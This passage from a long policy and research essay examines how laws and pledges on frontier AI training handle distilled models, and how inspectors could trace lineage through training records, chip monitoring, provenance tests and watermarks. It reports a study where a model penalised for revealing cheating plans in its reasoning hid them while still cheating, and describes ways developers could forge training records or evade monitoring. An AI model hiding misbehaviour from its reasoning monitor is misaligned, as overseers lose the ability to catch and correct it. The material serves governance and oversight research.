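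The act defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition would miss a general model that a company distilled from specialists of the same size, because the student isn't smaller than its teachers. Lawyers could argue about whether on-policy distillation is supervised, and about whether Luna's best student, which completed about two thirds as many app tasks as Luna, had similar capabilities.

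The clause covered only one generation of distilled models, because the teacher had to qualify as a frontier model through its own training. The $5 million cost threshold was also high. The act counted only the final training run, which for B might mean only the tuning. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU-hours, while DeepSeek reported using 147,000 for both of its large reward-trained models and the supervised data combined.

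Even if a student model met all these tests, its developer might have had no duties under the act. The act applied to "large developers", defined as those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. A start-up that made one distilled model for $6 million would have been exempt. The clause was mostly a way to stop big companies from moving their own models out of the law's reach.

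Critics disliked it anyway. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) discussed it under the heading of a "trap" and pointed out that the state had no practical way to enforce the act against a foreign developer without an American presence. Such developers would include some of the companies that Anthropic later accused of copying Claude.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million threshold.

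The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It adds that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. C would therefore be a frontier model if A was one, but B would be one only if its own training passed the threshold.

#### California

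New York copied this approach from California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same threshold and the same treatment of later training. This way of counting is odd for a training limit, because it includes reinforcement learning in the total but counts each operation the same as one used for pretraining.

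California's legislators seem to have expected a gap in the act's coverage. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and might require further legislation. A capable model distilled from a frontier model would fit that description.

#### The European Union

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this question in the most detail. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines explain which operations count toward that threshold. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

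A developer that starts from existing weights has to count the computing that went into them. If it trains on synthetic data that isn't public, it also has to count the computing that generated the data, even for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the computing for all 100.

A developer doesn't have to count the computing used to train a reward model or a teacher for distillation. It also doesn't have to count the computing used to generate public synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

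An invented example shows how little a teacher adds. The guidelines estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose A has 200 billion parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 4.8 \times 10^{25}$$

A and C are both well over the threshold. B's base model, Q, has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose A then generates 5 billion tokens of repairs and B is trained twice on the best billion. Generating text takes roughly a third as much computing per token as training on it, so A's generation adds about 2 × 10²¹ operations and B's tuning about 4 × 10²⁰. Together they raise B's total by less than 0.05%, leaving it at little more than half the threshold.

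If A's owner had published the repairs, B's developer could leave out even the cost of writing them.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reads the guidelines differently, saying that a distilled model carries over the computing of the original. That conflicts with the list of exclusions in the guidelines' annex. The reading may come from another passage, in which the Commission treats everything a provider does after a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to separate. On that view, a company's own small version of its large model might not be a new model. It is less clear whether this applies if the small version had its own pretraining run, as B did.

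The rules are different for a company that modifies somebody else's model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that such a company may become a provider if the modification uses more than a certain amount of computing, and that its duties then cover only the modification. A company that gave A a little chat tuning would probably stay below that threshold.

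The Commission's guidelines address which derived models are covered. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't change that scope. It sets out measures that providers can take to meet their existing duties.

| Legal text | Does later training of the same weights count? | Does learning from another model's outputs count? |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Not specified | Yes, for one generation and above a cost threshold |
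| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Yes | No separate rule |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No separate rule |
| EU compute guidelines | Yes, with special rules for outsiders | Only the cost of generating non-public data |

Apart from New York's abandoned clause, these texts resemble the weights rule. That approach is reasonable for laws that use computing power as a rough sign of capability, although it understates the capability of students like B. It would be a poor model for a training limit, because the number of operations doesn't show what kind of reward shaped the teacher. B could inherit everything the limit was meant to prevent through training that used a fraction of a percent of its total compute.

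### Pledges about written reasoning

AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem in their voluntary commitments. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to stop writing down such plans but often still cheated.

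This is an argument for leaving the reasoning alone. OpenAI had taken a similar position when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company wrote that it couldn't train the model's reasoning to comply with policies or please users if the reasoning was to be useful for monitoring.

A pledge not to reward written reasoning is a small-scale training limit. It restricts one kind of reward because of what that reward does to a model, but a developer can keep the pledge to the letter and still train on transcripts from a model whose reasoning someone else rewarded. Unless the pledge mentions such transcripts, it is most naturally read as covering only the developer's own reinforcement learning. OpenAI's statement about o1 didn't address transcripts from other models.

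DeepSeek made no such pledge for R1, but R1's training shows what a student model might inherit. Early in training, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. It then sampled the answers that would train the student models, dropping those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added a reward for harmlessness only after this sampling, and the reward model for harmlessness scored the reasoning as well as the final answer.

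DeepSeek's students therefore learned from reasoning that had been shaped by one reward, for language, and cleaned up by a filter. The harmlessness reward came too late to affect their examples. A developer who trains on the finished R1's transcripts gets reasoning that the harmlessness reward has shaped as well. DeepSeek and this developer could both truthfully say that they had never rewarded their student's reasoning, and only a record of which version of R1 wrote the text would show the difference.

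Filters can do similar damage without any reward. Suppose a teacher cheats in 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 60 of those. The student's developer removes these 60 transcripts. The remaining 940 contain 40 cheats, so the rate falls from 10% to about 4%. But someone reading the teacher's reasoning could have caught 60% of its cheating, whereas the student is trained only on cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. To keep the reasoning useful for catching cheating, the developer would do better to identify the cheats from the actions and remove all 100.

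A developer making a pledge that covered inheritance would have to disclose whether anyone had rewarded the reasoning of the model that wrote the transcripts, and whether anyone had selected the transcripts based on their reasoning. The pledge could safely be narrower than a limit on outcome reward by exempting examples that leave out the teacher's reasoning. The students that Kopiczko and colleagues trained only on a teacher's actions kept their own way of reasoning, so a model trained on such examples probably inherits little of the effect of any training on the teacher's reasoning.

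## Tracing lineage through training records

A law or pledge that covers model B is useless unless somebody can find out that model A wrote B's training data. The most obvious source of this information is B's developer, who could keep a record of the training and give it to an inspector.

### What B's record would contain

Much of the record would consist of cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from files of any size. Changing one character of a file gives a completely different hash, so an inspector who has the hash can confirm that a file is exactly the one the developer recorded.

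B started from the weights of Q, an unrelated pretrained model, and trained on T, the collection of A's successful repairs from which C had deleted the confusing ones. A complete record would look like this:

| Entry | What B's developer should write |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Fingerprint of Q |
| Training data | Fingerprint of T in its final form |
| Who wrote the data | A, with a fingerprint of A's weights and a link to A's own record |
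| Who graded or filtered the data | The software tests, then C, with a link to C's record |
| Objective | Next-token prediction on A's tokens |
| Horizon | No reward in B's training, but the tests judged whole attempts of up to 200 steps |
| Resulting weights | Fingerprint of B |

Suppose an inspector receives this record along with Q, T and B. She computes the three fingerprints, and they match. She repeats the training from Q on T and gets weights very close to B's, which is good evidence that T turned Q into B. She then follows the link to A's record and finds the outcome reward and its 200-step horizon.

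B's developer could stop her from getting that far by writing "human programmers" in the third row. The fingerprints would still match, and repeating the training would still give a result close to B, because the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the repairs.

The developer could also falsify the first row. It could tune Q on T, call the result an in-house base model, tune that on recipes, and record only the recipes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises the same problem for a trust that supplies training data, since a developer could train on a private collection first and on the trust's data afterwards. To rule this out, the record has to go back to a starting point that cannot already have been trained on T, such as random weights or a file that was public before T existed.

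Even honest developers can be unable to trace a model's lineage. If a data seller reformats T, its fingerprint changes, and the inspector can no longer match it to anything A's owner has published. B's developer also can't describe how A was trained unless A's owner has truthfully disclosed it.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, developers choose what to record about their models. According to *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), a model's metadata there can include its licence, base model and training datasets. These three fields don't record which model generated a dataset.

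The site's family trees also leave out teachers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and the recorded links between parents and children. The links cover fine-tuned models, adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights), quantizations (copies with less precise weights) and merges, all of which reuse the parent's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise counts a model as derived only if it inherits weights. In both studies, B would be a child of Q and A would be missing.

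C could appear as a child of A only if its developer said so. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) had earlier reported that, of more than 800,000 models, about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the model's origins. Many of the other cards named only the original pretrained model. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all models. If C's card named only the original pretrained model, it would list P and omit A, the one ancestor that a training limit is about.

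Records of training data are also sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) started with about 152,000 models that at least one user had liked, plus their ancestors. It could link only 39,942 of these, or 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets declared for an ancestor. A's name would most likely appear one step further back, in the dataset's own history, but *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) could identify only 68 links between datasets, equivalent to 2.82% of the datasets it studied.

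Software can fill some of these gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that a program that only lists the model names mentioned in a card found the right base model in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to guess from a model's configuration file and tags how it was made from another model. Including these guesses raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788.

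This helps if an uploader forgot to fill in a field, but not much if they lied, because they control the card, the tags and the configuration file.

### Bills of materials and signatures

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Software companies use these lists to find which of their programs contain a faulty library. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models, including their training data and the models they came from. Ajibode and colleagues point out that these formats depend on information that is often missing from the model's repository.

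For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 39% named a dataset, and none had anything in the field for training information. The tool may partly explain why that field was always empty, because the bills also had no statements of intended use, although model cards often include them. Filled fields can be uninformative too. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions had any real content.

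B's developer can digitally sign a bill of materials. The signature shows who issued the bill and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether its contents are true. A signed bill therefore shows that A wrote T only if B's developer chose to disclose it, and shows how A learned only if it links to an honest record from A's owner.

It would be better if the developer didn't write the record at all. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that produces a signed bill automatically during training, with fingerprints of the datasets. Intel's researchers go further in *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which works as follows:

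1. A program running alongside the training software fingerprints every file that goes in or comes out.
2. The training software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's operator can't easily interfere with and that can prove which software it loaded.
3. At the end of each stage, the program writes a statement of the inputs, the outputs and what happened to them, and signs it with a key created inside the protected environment.
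4. Each statement contains the fingerprints of the statements for its inputs, so the statements form a chain.
5. The statements go into a log that accepts additions but no deletions, so nobody can quietly replace one later.

If A had learned and written its repairs inside such a system, an inspector could trace B to T, T to A, and A to the program that rewarded it. She would still have to read that program to find the horizon, because she couldn't tell from a fingerprint what the code does.

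But B's developer can break the chain by copying the text of T into a new file. Atlas would fingerprint the new file correctly but have no history for it. The inspector could reject all data without a history, but that would exclude almost everything people have written so far, including the human repairs that a training limit should encourage developers to use.

In two small fine-tuning tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. But the protected environment ran on Intel CPUs. GPUs do most of the computation in large training runs, and Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for verifying them is incomplete. They also don't address physical attacks on the hardware or attempts to copy a model by querying it.

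### Repeating part of the training

Inspectors could also check a developer's account by repeating some of the calculations. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that developers save the weights at regular intervals during training, along with a record of which data they used in between and settings such as the loss. An inspector picks an interval, starts from the saved weights and trains on the recorded data. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), she accepts the interval if

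$$d\bigl(\theta_{i+1},\, g(\theta_i, x_i)\bigr) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta_{i+1}$ are the saved weights before and after, $x_i$ is the recorded data, $g$ is the training step and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is needed because tiny hardware differences prevent two runs from ending with identical weights.

Jia and colleagues designed their method to settle disputes about who owns a model, so it only had to defeat forgers who spend less on computing than the original training cost. B's developer has already paid for the real training and may be willing to spend much more to hide it.

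*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reviews several ways to fake a training record. A forger can pick supposedly random starting weights that are close to the final ones, or construct examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. In a gluing attack, the forger joins two training runs. For example, B's developer could train one model honestly on human repairs, secretly train B on T, and present the first run's checkpoints followed by B's last few.

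The sudden jump from one run to the other would look suspicious. The developer could disguise it by inventing checkpoints in between:

$$W = (1-a)\,W_{\text{human}} + a\,W_B$$

Setting $a$ to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 replaces the jump with ten small steps. An inspector who repeated the training for any of these steps would notice that it doesn't lead from one checkpoint to the next, but repeating every step would take as much compute as the original training.

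#### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues propose two cheaper defences. The first takes away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. A random seed determines both, and the developer has to compute the seed from the data itself:

$$s = H\bigl(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins strings and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number the developer picks. Changing one example changes the seed, and with it the order of all the others, so the developer can't design an example for a particular moment in training without changing when it appears. B started from Q, so the seed would fix only the order of B's repairs, and the inspector would have to check Q's history separately.

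The second defence relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.0. Before training on a repair, the model's loss on it is also about 3.0, so $M$ is near zero. Immediately afterwards the loss might be 2.7, which makes $M$ 0.3, and then the loss slowly drifts back up. In a genuine record, $M$ jumps at the checkpoint right after the model saw the data, but the invented checkpoints in the gluing attack don't show this jump. An inspector can see this by testing 1% of the data. These new checks take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any intervals she repeats.

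The method has trouble with undeclared data, since the inspector can't test whether the model has memorized text she has never seen. In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model and 18 checkpoints, Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to the training data for one interval between checkpoints. The memorization test didn't detect it, but the weights moved further than usual in that interval, and repeating the interval's training revealed the addition. They concede that a modest amount of data added to a few intervals would escape detection.

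That addition made up about 0.28% of the whole run. DeepSeek's samples for its student models would have been less than a tenth of that share, at about 0.02% of the Qwen2.5 pretraining data. A developer could probably hide a collection that small in a pretraining run, although spreading it so thinly might also reduce what the model learned from it.

Proof-of-training-data can show that B trained on T, but not who wrote T or how A learned. Choi and colleagues say the protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data as it learns and nobody can compute the seed in advance. On-policy distillation presumably has the same problem. So the protocol could check B's training, which uses a permitted objective, but not the training that the limit restricts.

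It is also demanding for both sides, because the developer has to hand over the weights, data and code, and the inspector needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

### Monitoring the chips

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a file. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes using the chips to check that developers report their runs at all.

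At random moments, built-in software on each chip would take a snapshot of the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and store a fingerprint of it. The developer would keep a record of every training run, detailed enough to explain each snapshot. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips, check that nobody had tampered with them and ask for the record behind each fingerprint. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a hidden stock.

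If a forbidden run uses $m$ of a company's $C$ chips and inspectors check $s$ of them at random, the chance that they miss all the guilty chips is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{C}\right)^{s}$$

If 1,000 out of 100,000 chips were used in a forbidden run and each saved a snapshot, checking 230 chips leaves about a 10% chance of missing them all. For the whole world, Shavit assumes 10 million chips and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations. Catching that run with 90% probability within a month of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

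Shavit says an inspector could learn from a training run's record, among other things, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning. This is close to the information needed to enforce a training limit, although it leaves out the horizon. But the inspector would have to know that the record is genuine, and Shavit's later work with Choi and Duvenaud did not solve that problem for reinforcement learning.

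#### Why B's training is hard to see

B's tuning would be tiny by comparison. As an illustration, suppose T has 800,000 samples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, which makes it slightly smaller than DeepSeek's collection. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through a student with 32 billion parameters takes

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20}$$

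operations. That is about 13,000 times below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Three passes would still be more than 4,000 times below it.

Shavit credits an Nvidia H100 chip with about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so nine of them running at full speed could finish one pass in a day. In his examples, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. Nine chips would save 0.9 snapshots in a day on average, and the chance that they save none at all is

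$$e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41$$

Chips run below full speed in real training, so the training would take more chip time and leave a few more snapshots, but inspectors would have to find those snapshots among millions of chips. Shavit acknowledges that the scheme can't cover small training runs and that people can do harm by fine-tuning existing models.

A's training is much easier to detect. DeepSeek spent 142,000 GPU-hours on its two reward-trained models, or about 5,900 chip-days, which would leave roughly 590 snapshots at the same rate. But if each chip had managed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU threshold. To cover this kind of training, a regulator would have to count the preceding pretraining or set a lower threshold for reinforcement learning.

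Several parts of the scheme did not exist when Shavit proposed it. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and he had no reliable way to tell model training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The scheme also can't detect training runs in countries that don't take part.

Compute monitoring can therefore detect the teacher's training much more easily than the distillation, so it is better suited to enforcing a limit on A than to finding B. If it worked, it might also supply the record of A's training that B's record has to link to. An inspector would still need to learn that B was distilled from A. If B's developer won't disclose this, she has to rely on the logs of whoever ran A or on tests of B.

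## Tracing lineage from the finished model

An inspector who has no honest records can still test the finished models. She might want to know whether a model shares weights with A, whether it learned from A's outputs, and whether any of its ancestors learned from long-horizon outcome reward. These are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Only C shares weights with A, and only B learned from A's outputs, but both have an ancestor that learned from long-horizon outcome reward.

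### Testing for shared weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so the new model often continues an odd fragment of text the way its parent would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this similarity in a statistical test of whether one finished model descends from another. The test needs only the models' answers, so it also works on a model that is available only through a paid service.

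The tester sends both models the same short random prompts and compares the first token that each one produces. She avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, because almost any model would get those right. If $f$ is the suspected parent, $g$ is the model under test and $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the prompts, their rate of agreement is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\bigr]$$

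Agreement of 45% means little by itself, since models that learned from similar web pages often agree anyway. The tester therefore also measures how often $g$ agrees with several control models, which do similar work but can't be its ancestors. For each control $i$, with agreement $\mu_i$, she computes

$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the two rates. Suppose C agrees with P on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. Then $z$ is about 3.9, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 20,000 tries. With only 200 prompts, $z$ would be about 1.0 and the gap would prove nothing. The suspected parent has to beat every control, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

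Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the positive results were correct (precision), and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models (recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test also picked up faint similarities between unrelated models.

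The test's accuracy depends heavily on which models serve as controls. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied one. If the suspected parent is a coding model and the controls aren't, any other coding model may look like its child. If a control is an undisclosed descendant of the suspected parent, the test can miss a real child.

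The parents in these benchmarks were pretrained models, so the results indicate how well an inspector could link C to P. But P might have thousands of descendants that were never trained with outcome reward. To link C to A, she would have to use P as a control and show that C agrees with A significantly more often than with P. The published precision and recall don't cover that harder comparison. For B, the test should correctly identify Q as the parent, which gives her no information about A.

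### Testing for a teacher

The candidate whose text B assigns the highest probability may not be B's teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this way of picking a teacher from four candidates and got poor results. The method never picked the right teacher when that teacher was Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Some models write text that any model can predict easily, and this can outweigh the effect of whatever the student learned from its teacher.

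Rawat and colleagues solved this by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint, such as the model it was before the distillation. Each candidate $k$ gets the score

$$s_k = \ell_R(y_k) - \ell_S(y_k)$$

where $y_k$ is the candidate's text and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average loss per token of the earlier checkpoint and the student. Suppose B's loss is 0.9 on A's text and 0.6 on an unrelated model's text. Judged alone, B seems closer to the unrelated model. But if Q's losses on the same texts were 1.3 and 0.7, training has lowered the loss by 0.4 on A's text and by only 0.1 on the other, which points to A.

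In controlled experiments, they tuned four small models on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers, using two sets of mathematics prompts. They kept the 19 students that had improved. The right teacher ranked first by the new score for all 19, although the test prompts came from a different set than the training prompts. For one student, they also tested checkpoints during training, and the right teacher already ranked first after 32 examples. DeepSeek-R1 then ranked first among ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from it, six of which DeepSeek had distilled itself.

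#### When the teacher may not be on the list

Those tests assumed that the true teacher was among the candidates. An inspector usually can't assume this, so she needs a rule for deciding when none of them is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues report distillation only if the gap between the two highest scores is significantly above a threshold on both sets of prompts and both sets point to the same teacher.

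Tracing lineage from the finished model is much harder. One test used a threshold set on some models and was then tried on others. When the threshold came from other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and produced no false matches when the true teacher was removed from the list. It detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. When the threshold came from different teachers, the test identified the wrong model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

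A regulator looking for students of A would have the same difficulty if she had never seen a known student of A. She would also need samples of A's text, which she can't get if A is secret.

The text has to include the teacher's reasoning. The method identified R1 every time with the reasoning included, but never when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, so it would probably work worst on closed models whose developers hide the reasoning. It also needs token probabilities from the student and a suitable earlier checkpoint. For B, that checkpoint would be Q. If B's developer refused to name Q, the test for shared weights might find it.

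Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers are unconfirmed. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, was clearly closer to DeepSeek-R1 than its November 2024 preview had been. R1 came out between the two, so the result suggests that QwQ-32B learned from it. R1 showed signs of OpenAI's o1, but that comparison used a much older and smaller DeepSeek model as its reference. For GPT-OSS, the researchers had no good reference and used GPT-2 XL. They call all these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so an independent repeat of the R1 result would be useful.

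Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, detect distillation without an earlier checkpoint. For image classifiers, they use the student's weights to generate inputs that it classifies confidently, then pick the candidate teacher whose outputs on those inputs are most like the student's. The method improved detection accuracy over the best earlier methods by 59.6% and 71.2% on two sets of images, and a version for image generators improved it by 20.0%. They didn't test language models, so it is unclear whether an inspector could use the approach on B.

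### Marks planted in a teacher's text

A's owner could make B easier to detect by watermarking A's text in advance. A text watermark uses a secret key to make some tokens slightly more likely than others. A reader wouldn't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model trained on marked text picks up the same slight preference. Even a tiny preference is easy to detect with enough data. If chance alone would make half of a student's predictions favoured tokens, and 52% of 10,000 are favoured, then $z$ is 4 and the probability of getting a share at least that high by chance is about 3 in 100,000. The paper found unmarked text hard to trace in the most realistic conditions.

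A watermark can be detected in a student model even when only some of its training text was marked. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detecting the mark from the student's outputs alone, at a significance level of 10⁻⁵, when at least 10% of the tuning data was marked. With access to the student's weights, the level was below 10⁻¹⁰.

Watermarking a teacher model's reasoning doesn't have to make it worse for training students. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on watermarked reasoning scored 81.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 78.8% for students of the unmarked teacher.

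A mark can also pass through grades. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students learned only from a teacher's numerical scores and never saw its text, yet they acquired a detectable mark in both the form of their answers and how they solved problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, though an attempt to remove it weakened it. An owner who planted such a mark in A's grades might therefore be able to identify H, which learned from human repairs and those grades.

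Watermarks are probably the best evidence an outsider could get that B learned from A. But A's owner has to add the watermark before anyone collects the text, so it can't help with the many unmarked trajectories already in circulation. It also requires the owner's cooperation, which a company that trained A in breach of a limit has good reason to withhold. Companies that want to catch imitators do have a reason to mark their outputs, and *Radioactive Feedback* cites an Anthropic post from August 2026 about a text watermark in Claude.

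### Mixed ancestry and later training

Rawat and colleagues tested students that each learned from a single teacher in their last stage of training. Many real models are trained differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 had several teachers, and Inkling went through a long round of reinforcement learning after it was tuned on other models' text. The published results don't show whether the method would still identify the right teachers in such cases.

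Paraphrasing is another open problem. If one model writes the answers and a second paraphrases them, Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would identify the writer, the paraphraser, both or neither. This could determine whether an inspector enforcing a training limit finds the ancestor that matters.

One model can also appear to derive from another because both learned from the same source. GPT-OSS seemed closest to DeepSeek-R1 and an early QwQ model, but o1 might have influenced all three. The true source can rank low if its developer hides its reasoning, as OpenAI does with o1.

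Heavy later tuning can weaken the similarity that the test for shared weights relies on. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that developers aren't trying to defeat the test, and say that a determined developer could make it less effective. Failing to find a parent model is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, especially for the developers a regulator worries about most.

### How many accusations would be wrong

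Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false accusations if few models descend from A. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 50 descend from A. The test flags 80% of the descendants and 2% of the unrelated models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descended from A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unrelated to A | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The regulator catches 40 models, misses 10 and wrongly flags 19. About a third of the flags are wrong:

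$$\frac{19}{40 + 19} \approx 32\%$$

If only 5 of the 1,000 models descended from A, the regulator would catch 4 and wrongly flag about 20 others, so more than 80% of the flags would be wrong.

The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report may therefore be higher than a regulator would get. In the larger of their two benchmarks, 383 of 531 models had a parent that the test could find. With the rates in the illustration, about 99% of the flags in such a collection would be correct.

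So a flag is a reason to ask a developer for records, but not enough to justify a penalty. A second test would help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would confirm, on average, 32 of the 40 correct flags and fewer than one of the 19 wrong ones. But two tests that both measure similarity would probably make many of the same mistakes.

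### Does reinforcement learning leave a signature?

If outcome reward left a recognisable sign in a model, an inspector could look for it without having to find A. Researchers have looked for such signs in models' weights and outputs.

#### Signs in the weights

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, to within 0.00001. Ordinary supervised tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. In R1-Zero, the first model DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning in its R1 work, 86.0% of the weights matched those of the base model after more than 8,000 training steps.

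However, the cause seems to be the kind of text the model trains on rather than the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues compared methods whose examples were close to what the model would have written anyway with methods whose examples weren't:

| Training | Examples close to the model's own writing? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on the model's own filtered answers | Yes | 91.2% |
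| The same, repeated over several rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| Ordinary supervised tuning | No | 6.8% |
| Preference training (DPO), familiar answers | Yes | 81.4% |
| Preference training (DPO), unfamiliar answers | No | 7.7% |

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and Mukherjee and colleagues count it as reinforcement learning. An inspector who found that most of a model's weights hadn't changed could infer that it had trained on text much like its own output, but not whether it had learned from test results after 200 steps or from people's preferences about single chat replies.

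She also couldn't see the sign in B. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) made similar comparisons and found that only 2.8% of the weights in DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 were unchanged, which is typical of supervised tuning. If B is similar, comparing it with Q would give much the same result whether the repairs came from A or from human programmers.

C's chat tuning would probably hide the sign too. Suppose reinforcement learning left 80% of P's weights unchanged in A, and the chat tuning then left 10% of A's weights unchanged. If the two stages changed weights independently, only 8% of C's weights would still match P's, and the combined change would look like ordinary supervised tuning. An inspector could see the earlier pattern only if she also had A.

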